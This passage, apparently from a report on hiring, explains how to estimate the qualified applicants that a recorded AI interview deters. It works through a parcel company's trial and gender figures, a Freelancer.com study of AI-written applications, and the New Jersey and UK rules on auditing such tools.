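In the trial, 990 of 3,000 visitors (33%) apply on the typed route, compared with 840 of 3,000 (28%) on the recorded route. That is a drop of 5 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2.7 to 7.3. The log showed 720 of every 1,000 visitors leaving, and the trial result implies that the recorded route caused about 50 of those departures.

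The company can now estimate its loss over a full year of using the recorded interview:

qualified people lost = eligible pool × fall in application rate × share who would have been accepted

The eligible pool is 12,000 people and the share who apply falls by 0.05, so the company loses about 600 applications. It does not know how many of those people it would have accepted, which could be anywhere from none to all 600.

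More data can narrow the range. Suppose the first screen also asks about experience, and the company never hires anyone with less than six months of it. The company compares the two routes separately for experienced and inexperienced visitors and finds that 30% of the 600 lost applications would have come from people without enough experience, so at most 70% could have been accepted. It also finds that 15% would have come from people who passed its work test in an earlier year and whose result is still valid, so at least 15% would have been accepted.

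The best evidence is the work test taken during the trial. On the typed route, 297 people pass, and on the recorded route 252 do, which is 45 fewer from 3,000 visitors, or 180 fewer from 12,000.

| Extra data | Share of lost applicants who would have been accepted | Qualified people lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0 to 600 |
| Experience and earlier test results | 15% to 70% | 90 to 420 |
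| Work test for applicants on both routes | About 30% | About 180 |

The figures in the top two rows are based on exactly 600, but chance alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 320 to 880. The 180 is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 5 to 355. To detect a loss of that size with 80% power, the company would need about 5,800 visitors on each route, almost everyone who comes in a year. The company can therefore learn fairly quickly that people are staying away, but it needs much longer to learn whether they were people it wanted.

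All these figures are net. If the recorded interview deterred 8% of visitors and attracted another 3%, the application rate would still fall by 5 points, but 960 people a year would have been deterred.

The company then repeats the calculation for women and men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible visitors a year | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Applied on the typed route | 34% | 32% |
| Applied on the recorded route | 26% | 30% |
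| Fall, with plausible range | 8 points (5 to 11) | 2 points (−1 to 5) |
| Applications lost a year | 480 | 120 |
| Qualified people lost, without extra data | 0 to 480 | 0 to 120 |
| Qualified people lost, from the work test | About 144 | About 36 |

A standard audit of the recorded route would find nothing wrong. Among those who applied, 30% of women and 30% of men passed the work test, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Among all eligible visitors, 7.8% of women and 9.0% of men applied and passed, a ratio of 0.87, which is still above the four-fifths threshold. The problem appears only in comparison with the typed route, where women were slightly more likely than men to apply.

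The trial cannot include people who had already stopped looking for customer-service work. If every employer in the area uses recorded interviews, there may be 2,000 qualified people in this group. They don't visit the page, so the company cannot assign them to either route, and its estimate of 600 lost applications excludes them. The company could advertise the typed route around some depots and see whether more people apply, but that would reach only people who still notice job advertisements.

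### When AI-written applications hide the loss

Applicants now have AI tools too, and these can raise the total number of applications even as some groups stop applying. Managers who receive more applications than ever may therefore doubt that a screening tool is driving people away.

Galdin and Silbert compared applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their data run from January 2021 to July 2024.

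| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Workers who applied | 92,048 | 134,431 |
| Average applications per worker | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Applications from people never hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| An application's chance of success, relative to before | 1.00 | 0.45 |

ChatGPT may not explain the whole increase, because other things changed over those years. But applying did become quicker, as the median time from first opening the job to submitting an application fell from 42 seconds before ChatGPT to 26 seconds by 2024.

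Making applications easier to write with AI helps the people who use it and hurts those who don't. Suppose a job would earn a freelancer $100 more than her next best option, and she used to have a 4% chance of getting it. Applying was worth $4, and writing a proposal by hand took $3 worth of effort. If her chance falls by the same proportion as on Freelancer.com, to 1.8%, applying is worth only $1.80, so she stops. A rival who spends 50 cents' worth of effort on an AI-written proposal continues.

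If people like her are concentrated in one group, an employer can't tell from its total applications that they have stopped applying. For example, an employer might receive 700 applications from group A and 300 from group B. A year later, it receives 1,900 from group A and 200 from group B. Its total has more than doubled, although group B's applications have fallen by a third.

Shares can also mislead in the other direction, by falling while a group's numbers rise. India's share of the Freelancer.com total fell from 36.5% before ChatGPT to 30.4% afterwards, but the total grew so much that the number from India still rose. An auditor needs the number of different people who apply from each group, as well as the group's share. It would also help to check how many of the people who applied regularly before the change still do.

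The study doesn't show whether any group left, and its data on first page views cover only people who later applied. But it suggests a reason good workers might become discouraged. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to simulate hiring without the information employers get from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

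More applications also give employers a reason to screen with software. If the software deters people who write their own applications, an even larger share of applicants may be people who use AI to send many applications.

### What official rules ask for

New Jersey comes closest to recognising these methods in law. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025, accept census figures, surveys and labour market data as possible evidence, alongside an employer's own records. Under the rules, an employer that recruits by word of mouth may break the law if this harms "potential applicants" from a protected group, unless it can justify the practice.

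New Jersey also adopted the federal Uniform Guidelines into its own rules and extended them to every characteristic its law protects, such as disability and age. The provision on discouraged applicants should therefore survive there even if the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

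However, New Jersey does not require employers to measure deterrence. Complainants must provide evidence that is "not hypothetical or speculative", and personal stories are not enough on their own. A woman who says that an AI interview deterred her would need figures that usually only the employer could collect.

British guidance focuses on the screening tool. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered. It wants employers to test their tools for bias and monitor the results, including through monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment*. Neither the ICO's expectations nor New Jersey's rules require employers to estimate how many eligible people did not apply.

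Employers have little reason to measure deterrence unprompted. Under the Uniform Guidelines, if the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the EEOC and other agencies will not usually expect an employer to examine each part. But the calculation for the whole process covers only applicants, so a step that drives women away before they apply can help the employer avoid closer scrutiny. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* adds that thorough work on fairness is expensive and that companies rarely suffer much when their algorithms discriminate. A trial like the parcel company's could also give a plaintiff the figures she needs to sue.

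The parcel company has a commercial reason to look for people who never applied, because it has vacancies for everyone who passes its test and is losing perhaps 180 people a year who would have passed. An employer with 50 good applicants for every job would barely notice the same loss.

### Who can do what

An organisation can start measuring without anyone's permission, ideally before it switches the tool on. Six months of visitor and application numbers under the old process would give it a baseline that it cannot recreate later. It can then record how many people reach each stage, ask those who leave why they left, and run a trial if it has enough visitors. An employer with 300 visitors a year would need almost nine years to reach 1,330 on each route. Its vendor could instead run one trial across many clients, provided it also reports results by type of job, because opposite effects can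 cancel out in the average.

An outside auditor can choose benchmarks and send testers without the organisation's help, but needs its cooperation for most other work. Brookings argues that auditors of hiring algorithms need direct access to some combination of data, code and trained models. It also argues that they should be paid before they deliver their results and have no other financial tie to the company. Access varies greatly in practice. An audit of the interview company HireVue examined only the documentation for one assessment, while academics who audited pymetrics examined data, source code and seven models.

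An auditor looking for deterred applicants would also need records such as the original visitor logs, every version of the advertisement and notice, and the dates and places where they appeared. Summary figures are not enough, because the company can choose where to start counting. The parcel company could report that 47% of people complete their applications by counting from the start of the form, although the figure is 28% when counted from the job page. If the company has run a trial, the auditor should see the plan written beforehand and the results for every group, so that the company cannot publish only the favourable ones.

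Only a statistical agency is well placed to find people who have stopped looking for work, because it can survey a random sample of the whole population. It could use an existing labour force survey to ask the question about jobs people wanted but did not apply for. If 2% of a sample of 10,000 said automated screening had put them off, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to follow the national trend, but 200 people would be too few to compare many occupations or groups. The agency could also link the answers to tax and employment records to see who later found work, as Dutch researchers linked registers to study unclaimed benefits.

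A regulator with the right legal powers could require employers to record the same stages in the same way, and could collect all their logs. It could then compare the parcel company with its rivals and check whether the 600 people who did not apply there each year went to another employer or faced the same recorded interview everywhere.
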